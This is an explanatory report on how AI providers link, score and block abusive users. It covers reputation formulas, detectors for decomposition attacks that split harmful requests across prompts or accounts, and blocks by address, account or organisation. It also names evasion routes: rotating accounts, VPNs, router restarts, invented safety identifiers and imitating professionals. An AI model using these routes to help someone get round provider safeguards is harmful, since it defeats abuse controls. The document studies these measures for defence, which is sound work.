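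Larger clusters also bring in more innocent accounts by mistake. Suppose a service has a million innocent accounts, and any two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of a mistaken edge between them. A single banned account would bring in about one innocent account. A cluster of 5,000 accounts, roughly the size of the pool that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, would bring in about 5,000. Those innocent accounts would have mistaken edges of their own, which would bring in nearly 5,000 more.

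Errors also build up along a chain of links. If each link has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, an account five links from the original offender has only a 59% chance of belonging to the same operator. A rule that closes the whole cluster closes this account along with the original offender's.

A provider can limit the damage by requiring a new account to match several members of a cluster. It can also act only on accounts linked directly to a proven offender, and decline to close accounts because of their links to one that was itself closed by association. These rules all let more evaders through, because a careful operator can have each account share a signal with only one other. It may therefore make sense to respond to weak links with a CAPTCHA or a closer look, and to ban an account only when there is evidence against that account itself.

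Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company closed an account because it was linked to another. In *Account deactivated after 6 hours*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that a second account "created using the same domain" was also deleted or locked immediately. OpenAI may have linked the accounts by domain, or both may have failed an unrelated check.

### Limits on paid accounts per device and card

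A provider can also limit how many accounts share a signal, without accusing anyone of misconduct. Around 2 November 2026, OpenAI began to restrict the number of paid accounts (Go, Plus and Pro) on one device or payment card, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese news report. Users who exceed the limit see the message "Device limit reached". Some users saw the limits as the first step towards a wave of account closures they reported on 8 November. OpenAI had not explained the closures.

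The German IT company ctsd says OpenAI limits the number of ChatGPT accounts per device to stop people from combining several cheap subscriptions to get more use than one allows. Its *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026) reports that signing out of an account does not free a place on the device and that OpenAI has not published the limits. The cost to an account farm is therefore hard to estimate. If the limit were three accounts per device and per card, a farm with 300 paid accounts would need 100 cards and 100 devices, or software that convincingly imitates the devices.

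OpenAI allows a phone number to verify the first API key for up to three accounts, and deleting an account does not reset the count, according to its *Creating a new ChatGPT account after deletion*.

Such limits spare the provider from deciding who is behind each account, but they can affect families. OpenAI asks each person to open their own account rather than share one. A family of five that follows this rule on one computer, paying with one parent's card, may look just like one person with five subscriptions. Strangers could also count toward each other's limit if OpenAI can't tell their laptops apart.

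### Sharing indicators between companies

A company's graph normally contains only its own customers. Someone banned from ChatGPT can open an account with Anthropic or Google the same day. Companies can reduce this gap by sharing indicators, which are data that help others recognise an operator, such as an email address, a proxy server or a scam's web domain.

Other online platforms already do this for child safety. Through Lantern, which the industry group Tech Coalition launched in 2023, companies share signals such as email addresses and usernames from accounts that broke their rules. Recipients are supposed to treat these as leads and investigate for themselves. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities, but this broad aim doesn't mean that they share lists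 of banned customers.

Companies can hash personal data before they share it. A hash function turns the same phone number into the same code every time, so two companies can find the numbers they have in common without exchanging the rest in readable form. But there are only 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash them all within minutes, so anyone who obtains a list of hashes made without a secret key could recover the numbers. Adding a secret key prevents outsiders from doing this, but not the companies that hold the key.

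Sharing indicators between companies can also spread mistakes. The receiving company usually can't see the prompts that led to the original ban, so it can't easily check the decision. If it passes the indicator on, a third company may receive reports from both and mistake them for independent evidence. A successful appeal to the first company won't help the user elsewhere unless that company also withdraws the indicator. Even a correct indicator can go out of date when a phone number or IP address is reassigned to someone else.

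## Scoring a requester from past behaviour

Once a provider has decided which accounts belong to one requester, it can combine their records into a reputation score. Companies rarely publish their scoring formulas. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a simple formula that shows how strong a flag is as evidence.

### What a flag is worth

The rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 that someone is an abuser are the same as a probability of 20%. For a requester who has sent *n* requests, the rule is:

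posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

The prior odds are the odds of abuse before the provider has seen any requests. Each likelihood ratio (LR) is the chance that an abuser's request would produce the observed result (a flag or no flag) divided by the chance that an ordinary user's request would produce it.

Suppose one requester in 10,000 is an abuser, and a filter flags 20% of an abuser's requests and 0.5% of an ordinary user's. The 20% figure accounts for the harmless requests that abusers also send. If a quarter of an abuser's requests are bad and the filter catches 80% of those, it flags 20% of the total. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's monitors caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases and 94.8% of the biology cases in deliberately difficult test sets. It gives no false-flag rate alongside those results, so outsiders can't work out the likelihood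 ratio of a real OpenAI flag.

In the example, a flag multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.005, or 40. An unflagged request multiplies them by 0.80/0.995, or about 0.80, so about 17 unflagged requests cancel one flag.

If a new requester's first three requests are all flagged, the odds that the requester is an abuser become 40³/9,999, or about 6.4 to 1, a probability of 86%. Counting people gives the same result. Among 100 million requesters there are 10,000 abusers, and about 80 of them will get three flags in their first three requests. About 12 of the 99.99 million ordinary users will too, so about 80 of the 92 people with this record are abusers.

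The same three flags mean much less if the requester has also sent many unflagged requests:

| Requests sent | Flags | Probability of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 86% |
| 10 | 3 | 58% |
| 20 | 3 | 14% |
| 50 | 3 | 0.02% |
| 100 | 3 | about 1 in 240 million |

A count of flags is misleading without the number of requests. An abuser who sent 100 requests would typically have about 20 flags, so if a requester has only three flags in 100 requests, an ordinary user with some bad luck is a far better explanation.

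The last figure in the table greatly overstates the certainty, though, because the formula allows for only two kinds of people. Someone who uses one account for a year of homework and three serious attempts at misuse would score as almost certainly innocent. A provider can reduce this problem by scoring each subject or project separately, or giving extra weight to the worst requests.

### Repeated flags and stricter filters

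Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the flags are independent. If a novelist asks for help with a scene about a hacker and the filter wrongly flags the first request, it will probably flag the next few too, because they concern the same scene. Suppose that after one flag, every further request in the conversation has a 50% chance of being flagged, whoever sends it. The second and third flags then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability of abuse stays at 0.4%, its value after one flag, instead of rising to 86%. A provider can avoid most of this error by counting at most one flag per conversation.

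The value of a flag also changes when the provider changes its filter. According to OpenAI, its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, but cause some friction for harmless users. Suppose a stricter filter flags 40% of an abuser's requests and 5% of an ordinary user's. It catches twice as many of the abuser's requests as before, but each flag now multiplies the odds by only 8. Three flags in three requests would give a probability of about 5% that the requester is an abuser. A provider that kept its old three-flag rule after such a change would start restricting many people whose behaviour had stayed the same.

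### Letting old evidence fade

Most providers will also want old evidence to count for less. An account may have changed hands, a student may have finished the course that led to the flags, or engineers may have fixed the filter that produced them. One way to do this is to take logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition, and then shrink each term with age:

score = log₂(prior odds) + Σ *w*ᵢ × 2^(−*a*ᵢ/*h*)

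Here *w*ᵢ is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio of request *i*, *a*ᵢ is the request's age, and *h* is the half-life, the time after which a request counts half as much. In the example, a requester starts at −13.3, a new flag adds 5.3, and a new unflagged request subtracts 0.3. A score of zero means even odds.

With a half-life of 30 days, the score of the requester with three flags in three requests falls from 86% to about 2.5% after a month without activity. This helps an innocent person who had a bad day, but also an abuser who can wait a month, so the half-life should depend on how patient the provider expects abusers to be. A teenager testing the limits of a chatbot may lose interest within a day, while a state-backed group can rotate accounts and come back to each one later.

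A long record of harmless requests can also hide later misuse. Without any decay, 1,000 unflagged requests lower the score by about 315 points, and it would take 59 flags to offset them. Anyone who stole or bought that account could misuse it for a long time before its score looked suspicious. A simple remedy is to keep the score from falling below its starting value. Three flags in a row would then bring even the oldest account to 86%, while flags scattered among hundreds of harmless requests would still have little effect. Factories use a similar method, called a cumulative sum chart, to detect quickly when a machine that has run well for months begins to fail.

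### Professionals who look like abusers

The example so far leaves out people whose legitimate work resembles abuse. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its own systems, may ask for the same exploit code as a criminal. Suppose one requester in 1,000 is a security or biology professional, and the filter flags their requests as often as an abuser's.

Among the 100 million requesters there are now 100,000 professionals, and about 800 of them will get three flags in their first three requests. The 80 abusers and 12 ordinary users have the same record, so the probability that a requester with this record is an abuser drops from 86% to 9%.

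More flags hardly help to identify abusers. They soon rule out ordinary users, but professionals outnumber abusers ten to one, and each professional is as likely as each abuser to trigger another flag. The probability of abuse therefore can't exceed one in 11, or about 9%, however many flags a requester accumulates.

The limit depends on the two groups having the same flag rate. If the filter flagged only 10% of a professional's requests, a long record would eventually distinguish the groups. The provider would need about 100 requests from a typical abuser to move from odds of 10 to 1 against abuse to 10 to 1 in favour. That may be too late to prevent the harm, and the abuser can lower the estimated odds of abuse by imitating a professional more closely. When the requests look alike, behaviour alone cannot distinguish the groups, so the provider needs other evidence, such as a verified employer.

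OpenAI acknowledges the problem, calling account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and saying that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. It says it may act against dual-use activity (work that could serve good or bad ends) when it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation towards harm. These signs could help distinguish abusers from professionals when a count of flags can't. But professionals also escalate when they move from finding a flaw to proving that it is exploitable, and abusers can avoid mentioning a motive.

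### Choosing a threshold

Whether 9% is enough to act on depends on the action. Suppose restricting an abuser does an amount of good *B*, and restricting an innocent person does an amount of harm *C*. Restricting a requester then does more good than harm on average if the probability of abuse is above *C*/(*B* + *C*). If a wrongful ban does as much harm as a justified one does good, the threshold for a ban is 50%. If an extra automated check delays an innocent person by only a few seconds, *C* might be a hundredth of *B*, and the threshold would be about 1%. In the example, the provider could reasonably run extra checks on both the professionals and the abusers, but it should not ban either group.

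OpenAI's published measures follow a similar scale. For accounts that cross its risk thresholds, the system card lists additional monitoring, stricter blocking, a prompt to apply for trusted access, the loss of advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities, and suspension or a ban. The thresholds differ between products, and OpenAI does not publish them.

The mildest of these measures was temporarily checking every request from an account. In June 2026 an OpenAI help page gave the rules for these checks, which applied to two of the GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. The checks ended once the account's recent activity no longer looked risky enough to require them and a set period had passed. New risky activity could extend that period, and OpenAI gave no standard duration. OpenAI also planned to apply the checks across ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, so a programmer's work in Codex could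 slow down their conversations in ChatGPT.

A user who didn't want to wait could sometimes retry the request with Luna, a faster but less capable model without these checks. If the score was mistaken, that user got a slower or weaker answer, which is much easier to justify than a ban when the probability of abuse is low. Clicking the thumbs-down button on a blocked answer didn't remove the account-level checks.

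By late July the help page, now called *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer described account-level checks. OpenAI may have changed the rule or only its description. The system card published on 9 July still listed extra monitoring as a measure OpenAI might apply to an account.

Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily apply "enhanced safety filters" to users who repeatedly violate its policies. These filters make its detection models more sensitive, and Anthropic removes them after a period with few or no violations. The document doesn't define the period or the number of violations, and it warns that the system can produce both false positives and false negatives.

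It makes sense to judge such a user's next request more strictly, because an ambiguous question is more likely to be part of an attack if it comes from someone with a bad record. But a stricter filter will produce more false flags, which could keep an innocent user under suspicion. Suppose someone sends 50 harmless requests a week. If the normal filter flags 0.5% of them, the user has a 78% chance of a week without flags. If the stricter filter flags 2%, the chance falls to 36%. A provider can avoid this problem by using the normal filter's results to decide when to lift the restriction, or by having a person check the flags first.

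Some of OpenAI's measures for businesses that build on its models don't depend on a score that fades over time. For suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI can suspend access for seven days. In high-confidence cases under its general API safety rules, OpenAI blocks an end user's safety identifier and says it currently can't unblock it. Because such a block doesn't fade, it needs much stronger evidence than an extra check does.

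### Why newcomers pay

All these scores depend on the requester keeping the same identity. Someone with a bad score can abandon the account and open a new one, so a provider has to decide how to treat requesters it knows nothing about.

*The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large community whose members repeatedly meet at random and can either cooperate or take advantage of each other. Newcomers replace members who leave, and anyone can freely take a new name. If the community treated newcomers as well as established members, a cheat could exploit someone, change names and carry on. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members until they have earned a good reputation, because a cheat who changes names then has to go through that treatment again.

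Distrusting newcomers is wasteful, because most of them are honest. But Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement achieves significantly more cooperation when people sometimes make mistakes. If people never made mistakes, a community could welcome newcomers and threaten to distrust all of them after a single betrayal. Since people do make mistakes, someone will soon trigger that punishment by accident, and everyone will suffer.

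An AI provider can give new accounts low usage limits, extra checks or a wait before they can use the most capable models. These restrictions deter abuse only if the burden they place on an abuser outweighs the value of each new account. Honest newcomers face the same restrictions, but usually only once, while an abuser who keeps losing accounts faces them with every new one.

Bayes' rule also gives a reason to be wary of new accounts. Suppose that among 10,000 people there is one abuser who opens a new account every week, while everyone else opens one every five years. In a year the abuser opens 52 accounts and the others open about 2,000, so the abuser is behind about 2.5% of new accounts. If the provider can't link those accounts, a flag on a new account's first request means a much higher probability of abuse than the same flag on an established user's request. At the earlier flag rates,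 about 10 of the abuser's accounts and 10 of the honest ones will be flagged on their first request, so a new account flagged this way has about a 50% chance of being the abuser's.

The provider would then have good statistical grounds for restricting an honest newcomer after one mistaken flag, even though it would ignore the same flag on an old account. This could happen to anyone who has just bought their first computer, lost access to an old email account or deleted their history for privacy.

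Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to avoid mistreating newcomers. The first is an entry fee. At $20 per account, a person who keeps an account for five years pays $4 a year, while an abuser who opens a new one every week pays over $1,000 a year. Unlike poor treatment, the fee isn't wasted, since someone else receives the money, but it shuts out people who can't afford it. The second is for a trusted intermediary to give each person a single pseudonym for each community. Members could then remain anonymous but couldn't discard a bad reputation. An AI provider would still have to trust the intermediary to check that nobody registered twice.

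### Detectors that remember earlier requests

A score built only from flags loses the content of the requests, including any connection between them. Researchers have tested detectors that keep some of the text, partly to catch decomposition attacks, in which each request may look harmless on its own.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from two sets of questions. Leading models with strong safety training refused the first set but answered the second, which came from an existing collection about hazardous subjects. A model broke both sets into smaller questions, and detectors had to identify which set each one came from. Llama Guard, a safety filter released by Meta, did little better than guessing when it judged one prompt at a time, with an AUC of 0.60. Training it on examples from the test raised the AUC to 0.76.

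The researchers then simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts and tested how well the detectors classified each user as a whole. A detector that read only the most recent prompts worked well when half of a harmful user's prompts were harmful. It failed when the user had sent so many harmless prompts since the harmful ones that it no longer read the harmful ones. A second design kept up to 30 of the user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a model read them together. This improved the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained version of Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model. The larger model probably gained more because it was better at finding a common purpose in a list of prompts.

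Keeping the worst prompts solves the dilution problem from the homework example, but when the detector with memory was set to catch 90% of the harmful cases, only 13% to 19% of its flags were correct. It stayed in that range as the harmful share of a user's prompts fell from one in 10 to one in 400. Over the same change, the proportion of correct flags fell from 16% to 0.4% for a detector that judged each prompt separately.

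The harmless users in this test also asked about hazardous subjects, so they resembled the professionals in the earlier example more than the general public. Someone who asks about recipes should be easier to clear. But abusers probably make up a much smaller share of users on real services than in the test, which would make a flag less reliable.

Keeping only the worst prompts also means the score again ignores how many prompts a user sent in total. The 30 most suspicious prompts out of 10,000 will usually look worse than the 30 most suspicious out of 50, even if both users are innocent. A provider would need to compare heavy users with other heavy users.

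Even an accurate detector may react at the wrong time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents. In the decomposition cases, the monitors that judged the agent's actions separated harmful conversations from harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.95. But every monitor did poorly when credited only for a first flag raised between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. A late flag can still lower a reputation score and help stop the next attack, but an early one may interrupt someone who has done nothing wrong.

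Pramod and colleagues studied single conversations, and the 2025 benchmark assumed that each user kept a stable account. A provider that can't link an abuser's accounts can instead look for similar activity across all its customers. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on cyberattacks divided among several accounts. The system gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group contains enough suspicious material, or a single request looks suspicious enough, a language model reviews the worst examples together and decides whether to refuse the current request. About 99% of requests pass with almost no added delay.

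The researchers hid the attacks among harmless conversations. The table compares their system with a standard monitor that reads one conversation at a time. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
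| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |

The new monitor was better in both conditions, but both monitors caught fewer campaigns when there was more harmless traffic and they had to keep false alarms low. A real service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. On a service with a million conversations a day, even a 1.5% error rate would interrupt 15,000 of them. A provider could therefore use such a monitor to refuse a request or start a review, but could hardly rely on it to ban people automatically.

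The system also shows why decay matters. During two months of testing by six people who tried to defeat it, Brown and colleagues found that ambiguous examples stayed in its memory for too long and caused many false alarms. They reduced the problem by removing duplicates and showing the language model only the most suspicious examples. The testers also found, unexpectedly, that the monitor caught some people trying to get round a model's refusals, because such people tend to reuse versions of the same prompt, even after switching accounts.

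Grouping strangers by the similarity of their requests also risks guilt by association. Thirty students who do the same security exercise on the same evening may look like one attacker with 30 accounts. Sun and colleagues proved that if harmful and harmless requests arrive in groups that the provider can't tell apart, the provider can stop more attacks only by blocking more harmless requests.

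## Blocking addresses, sessions, accounts and organisations

Once a score justifies a restriction, the provider has to decide what to block. A server at the edge of its network receives the IP address first and can refuse a connection before the provider identifies the caller. The application behind that server reads the session token or API key, looks up the account and its organisation, and counts recent requests. The provider's last chance to block is at the conversation, just before the model starts to answer.

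The table lists the main kinds of block, roughly from narrowest to widest, with typical values.

| Block | What the provider matches | Where the check runs | How long it lasts | Who else it may hit | How the target returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a conversation | The conversation's ID | Just before the model | For good | Someone whose question the filter misread | Starts a new conversation |
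| Revoking a session or key | The session token or API key | The application | For good | The owner's other software, if it uses the same key | Logs in again or creates a new key |
| Limiting requests | A count per account, key or address | The edge or the application | Minutes to a day | Heavy users | Waits, or spreads requests over several accounts |
| Suspending or closing an account | The account's ID | The application, after login | Days, or for good | Everyone who shares the login | Opens a new account |
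| Blocking an address or range | All or part of the IP address | The edge | Hours to months | Other users of the address, now or later | Gets a new address or uses a VPN |
| Blocking a country | The location a database gives for the address | The edge, and at sign-up | As long as the policy | Travellers, and people the database misplaces | Uses a VPN or proxy abroad |
| Closing an organisation | The organisation's ID | The application | Days, or for good | Colleagues and customers | Registers a new organisation or buys from a reseller |

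### Conversations, sessions and request limits

A provider can easily end a conversation in a chat window, because it stores the conversation and can lock it. This is harder in an API, where a customer's software may resend the whole history with each request without marking it as part of an earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes this problem in a system that monitors the model, not the user, for misbehaviour. The system can stop a conversation only if the customer's software uses certain features that preserve context between requests. Blocking a misbehaving user's conversation would be difficult for the same reason.

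Revoking a session mainly helps the owners of hijacked accounts. The hijacker loses access, and the owner can change the password and log in again. An abuser who owns the account can also log in again, so revocation alone does little to stop them. Revocation may also not take effect immediately, because some services accept a token without a database check until it expires.

A provider can also slow a requester down. In products built on its API, OpenAI may run extra checks before showing any of an answer that would normally appear word by word. If the checks fail, the user sees none of the answer.

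### Suspending and closing accounts

According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned users can still log in to reach an appeal form and, in many cases, download their data. The provider therefore has to block their access to the model without blocking their login.

OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that a ban can also cover the user's other accounts and include steps to stop them from opening new ones. This depends on the linking methods described earlier, so it repeats their errors.

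Developers can trigger a suspension by testing their own products. *OpenAI Access Blocked* (Nell, 2025) describes how Microsoft's Azure cloud service temporarily blocked access to an OpenAI model while Nell's team was "testing various prompts". The error message mentioned behaviour that might violate the content policy, but Nell had to ask on a support forum what had caused the block. OpenAI advises developers to test their applications with inputs from people trying to break them. A developer who follows this advice may look much like an attacker to an automated monitor.

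### How long to block an address

Internet providers give many homes a dynamic IP address, which they can later reassign to another customer. If the address is still blocked after the reassignment, the block affects the new customer instead of the offender.

Suppose customers keep an address for *T* days on average, and a change is equally likely at any moment. The chance that the target still has the address *t* days after the block began is then

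*P*(*t*) = e^(−*t*/*T*)

This falls to half when *t* = *T* ln 2, or about 0.69*T*. After that, the block is more likely to affect a later user than its target. *Why IP-based Subject Access Requests Are Denied?* (2021) cites an average of 9.3 days from the study by Mishra and colleagues. Using that average as *T* would put the halfway point at 6.4 days.

Some internet providers change addresses on a schedule instead. In *Reasons Dynamic Addresses Change*, Padmanabhan analysed 2015 data from small measuring devices on home connections around the world. Deutsche Telekom in Germany reassigned addresses after 24 hours, and Orange in France after a week. If the abuse happens at a random point in that period, the person being blocked will keep the address for another half period on average.

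| How often the address changes | When the block becomes more likely to hit someone else | Share of a 30-day block that falls on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Every 24 hours | After 12 hours | 2% |
| Every week | After 3.5 days | 12% |
| At random, every 9.3 days on average | After 6.4 days | 30% |
| At random, every 60 days on average | After 42 days | 79% |

Lifting the block at the halfway point applies the 50% threshold for a ban from the earlier example and assumes that the provider was initially sure of its target. If it was only 80% sure, the 9.3-day case reaches that threshold after 4.4 days. A provider that shows visitors a quick CAPTCHA instead of blocking them can continue for about 43 days under the 1% threshold for mild checks.

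A single average also hides large differences between homes. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) followed similar devices for 16 months, mostly in Europe and North America. About 59% never changed address, while 4% were on connections that changed address about once a day. It would make more sense to set the length of a block by internet provider, which a service can look up from the address. Padmanabhan suggested using known reassignment periods in this way to remove old entries from blocklists.

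Public blocklists already drop such addresses fairly quickly. APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), a summary of the same research by the Asia-Pacific address registry, reports that 77% of the listed addresses in these fast-changing ranges were removed within two days, compared with 42% of all listed addresses. But even two days is too long when an address changes daily. Some reused addresses stayed listed for 44 days, the full length of one measurement period, so their true listings may have been longer. The researchers proposed putting reused addresses on a separate "greylist". A provider could then ask visitors from those addresses to log in or pass an extra check.

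The decay model also assumes that the target waits for the address to change. At Orange, even the shortest outages led to a new address, so a blocked customer could get one by restarting the router. The block would then fall almost entirely on whoever received the old address next.

Blocking a wider range doesn't reliably solve this. Padmanabhan found that at most internet providers, about half of new addresses fell outside the old address's /16 range, a block of 65,536 addresses that share their first 16 bits. A third of all changes crossed into a different /8 range, so an AI provider that blocked the old address's entire /8 range, about 16.8 million addresses, would still miss them.

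The newer IPv6 addresses are better suited to long blocks. *DynamIPs* (Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2020) found that customers often keep them for months. But devices may change the last part of an IPv6 address themselves, so the provider has to block the part that identifies the home connection.

Lists of proxies go out of date too. In the Snowflake system, volunteers relay traffic for people in censored countries. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) found that a list of these relays fell to about 65% coverage a week after its last update. An AI provider that blocks residential proxies would likewise have to keep finding new ones.

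### Blocking a country

A country block works like a very large address block, but it is based on a policy about users' location rather than on their behaviour. It can also lead to an account ban, because Anthropic may close an account created from an unsupported location.

Rules on supported regions let a provider act when it can't prove misuse. Anthropic describes two cases of research on venoms and toxins that could have served medicine or weapons. Its biological filter let most of the work through, as designed, but the company banned the accounts in May 2026 under its regional rules. Location was easier to establish than intent, but the same rule would exclude a researcher in the same place whose work had no military use.

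### When an app's users get its developer banned

A developer can lose access to an AI model because one of their app's users misused it. Suppose one person in 10,000 is an abuser. An app with 50,000 users will have about five, and the chance that it has at least one is over 99%. If a provider closed a developer's account after any user's misuse, hardly any large app would keep its access.

In *Any suggestions for Preventing openai API abuse*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the maker of some free text tools reported that OpenAI had banned their account because users entered abusive prompts, including some about self-harm and child abuse. The tools ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and the developer had already added OpenAI's free moderation filter and a limit on requests from each IP address.

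Another forum user's service blocked any address that posted more than 25 questions in 24 hours. Under that limit, someone could make 1,000 tries in 40 days from one address, or in one day from 40. The limit would not stop a visitor who sent one appalling prompt and left. The developer thought a login system might help, but the tools relied on advertising and a login page could drive visitors away.

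### OpenAI's safety identifiers

Developers can attach safety identifiers, which are hashed usernames or email addresses, to requests so that OpenAI can slow down or block one of an app's users without affecting the rest. A hashed email address is only partly private, for the same reason as a hashed phone number. Vercel, which routes requests to several AI providers, also allows a random ID, according to its guide *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*. A random ID avoids this problem if the developer keeps the list that connects IDs to people. Vercel forwards the identifier to OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic, depending on whose model is used.

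OpenAI can send developers notices about a particular identifier so they can investigate it themselves. Identifiers matter most when OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity. It may temporarily cut off the whole organisation if it has no identifiers, but if it has them, it may cut off only the affected user, after human review and warnings.

The developer also has to attach the identifier consistently. OpenAI doesn't carry it over between its interfaces, so an app that sends it with text requests must also send it with image requests. If the developer forgets, OpenAI can't tell which user requested the images.

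The identifier depends on how the developer recognises people. If a blocked user registers again with another email address, the new account gets a new identifier and escapes the block. Visitors to the free text tools had no accounts, so the developer could have sent only session IDs, which a visitor might replace by clearing their cookies. Identifiers would have helped OpenAI see that the bad prompts came from a few sessions, but they wouldn't have kept out the people behind them.

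A dishonest developer could also invent a new identifier for every request to make one heavy abuser look like thousands of casual users. OpenAI can partly deter this because it still holds the organisation responsible for repeated violations. That gives developers a reason to police their users, but it also means identifiers can't fully protect honest developers.

Similarly, Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* invites developers to send hashed user IDs and recommends that they warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders themselves. However, Anthropic bases its own warnings to API customers on violations across the customer's entire account.

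### Closing a whole company's access

On 17 April 2026, Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to more than 60 Claude accounts at once. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's email cited a breach of its usage policy without naming the rule, and that employees lost the integrations and conversation histories they used every day. Belo executive Pato Molina complained on X, and Anthropic restored access after about 15 hours. The only explanation to emerge was that the suspension had been a false positive, which NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* also reports. It is unclear whether the error began with one employee's prompts, a mistaken link to another customer or something else.

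An employee of an agricultural technology company described a similar ban that month in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a post on the forum Hacker News. The employee, posting as alpinisme, wrote that about 70 colleagues woke up to suspension emails. Each email offered a personal appeal form, so alpinisme first searched their own recent activity for a cause. Colleagues realised that the ban covered the whole company only when they compared notes on Slack. The company's account administrators had received no warning either.

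Closing a company's access because of one employee makes false positives much more harmful. Suppose each employee has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of being banned by mistake. In a firm of 60, individual bans would wrongly exclude 0.06 people a year on average. If one mistaken ban cut off the whole firm, the firm would have about a 6% chance of losing access each year, and the average would rise to 3.5 people. A provider could reduce this harm by suspending only the flagged employee and asking an administrator to investigate.

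Acting against a whole organisation is easier to justify when it has directed the abuse. Anthropic says it tries to attribute networks of proxy accounts to a specific organisation "instead of banning proxy accounts individually". In one of its cases, the Chinese AI company Zhipu rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts over ten days to extract Claude's reasoning. Banning one account would have removed less than 0.4% of the pool, and Zhipu could have continued with the rest.

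An organisation in this sense may be registered as several organisations in a provider's customer database. The studio behind the fake dating apps used many throwaway organisations, and Anthropic banned those along with accounts held by the studio's employees. Closing only one registered organisation would have left the others active.

A pool of accounts can also serve several operators. Some of the accounts in the Alibaba case carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, another Chinese technology company. In a separate case, a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers looked like one user. Anthropic could reasonably close such a relay for unauthorised resale, but it would need separate evidence to hold all the customers responsible for one customer's requests.

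## When many people share one address

Strangers who share an IP address can look like one user to an AI provider, just as the customers of a reseller's relay can. A phone company, university or employer may set up its network so that hundreds or thousands of people send requests from one address, and many of them don't know it.

### Why people share addresses

IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, uses 32-bit addresses, so there are about 4.3 billion of them, fewer than one for each person on Earth. By the early 2010s, the regional registries that hand out addresses had run out of unallocated ones, as Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users* (2025), a study by the web delivery company Cloudflare. Internet providers responded by putting more customers behind each address they already had.

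Carrier-grade NAT lets many homes share one public IP address, just as a home router lets one family's phones and laptops share one. The internet provider's equipment gives each connection a port number and uses it to send replies to the right home. An AI provider sees the shared address and the port, but only the internet provider has the records that connect them to a customer.

Universities, offices, cafés and airports also send many people's traffic through a few gateways. Company VPNs do the same for staff who work from home, and commercial VPNs and privacy relays, such as Apple's Private Relay, do it for people who want to hide their address from websites. Unlike customers behind carrier-grade NAT, people who use a commercial VPN have usually chosen it and can turn it off.

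The newer system, IPv6, has 128-bit addresses and would end the shortage, but adoption has been slow. *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (2025) cites figures showing that nearly half of Google's users could connect over IPv6 by 2025, while IPv6 carried only about 8% of the traffic at AMS-IX, a large Amsterdam exchange where networks pass traffic to each other.

### Who shares the most

Decades ago, the largest blocks of IPv4 addresses went mainly to organisations in North America and Europe, so countries where most people came online later have fewer addresses per user. Giotsas and Fayed found the highest ratios of users to addresses in large parts of Africa and South Asia. People in poorer countries also depend more on mobile networks, where carrier-grade NAT is common. In Cloudflare's traffic, African addresses behind carrier-grade NAT also had more distinct browsers per address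 than those on other continents.

Habib and colleagues, however, found little relationship in their data between how concentrated a country's traffic was on a few addresses and how many addresses the country had per person. Having a single dominant internet provider didn't explain the concentration either. In Syria and Cuba, one company in each country carried over 99% of the requests, yet both countries' traffic was among the most evenly spread across addresses.

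These findings don't rule out scarcity as a cause of sharing, because a country where each address had exactly 500 users would count as having no concentration. But scarcity can't be the whole explanation, since Giotsas and Fayed found that many networks with more addresses than users had installed carrier-grade NAT.

The burden on some poorer countries is clear whatever the cause. Four of the five countries with the most concentrated traffic were in sub-Saharan Africa. In Zimbabwe, 5% of addresses sent 83% of the requests, so blocking a few busy addresses could cut off a large share of the country's users.

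### Fifty false flags a day

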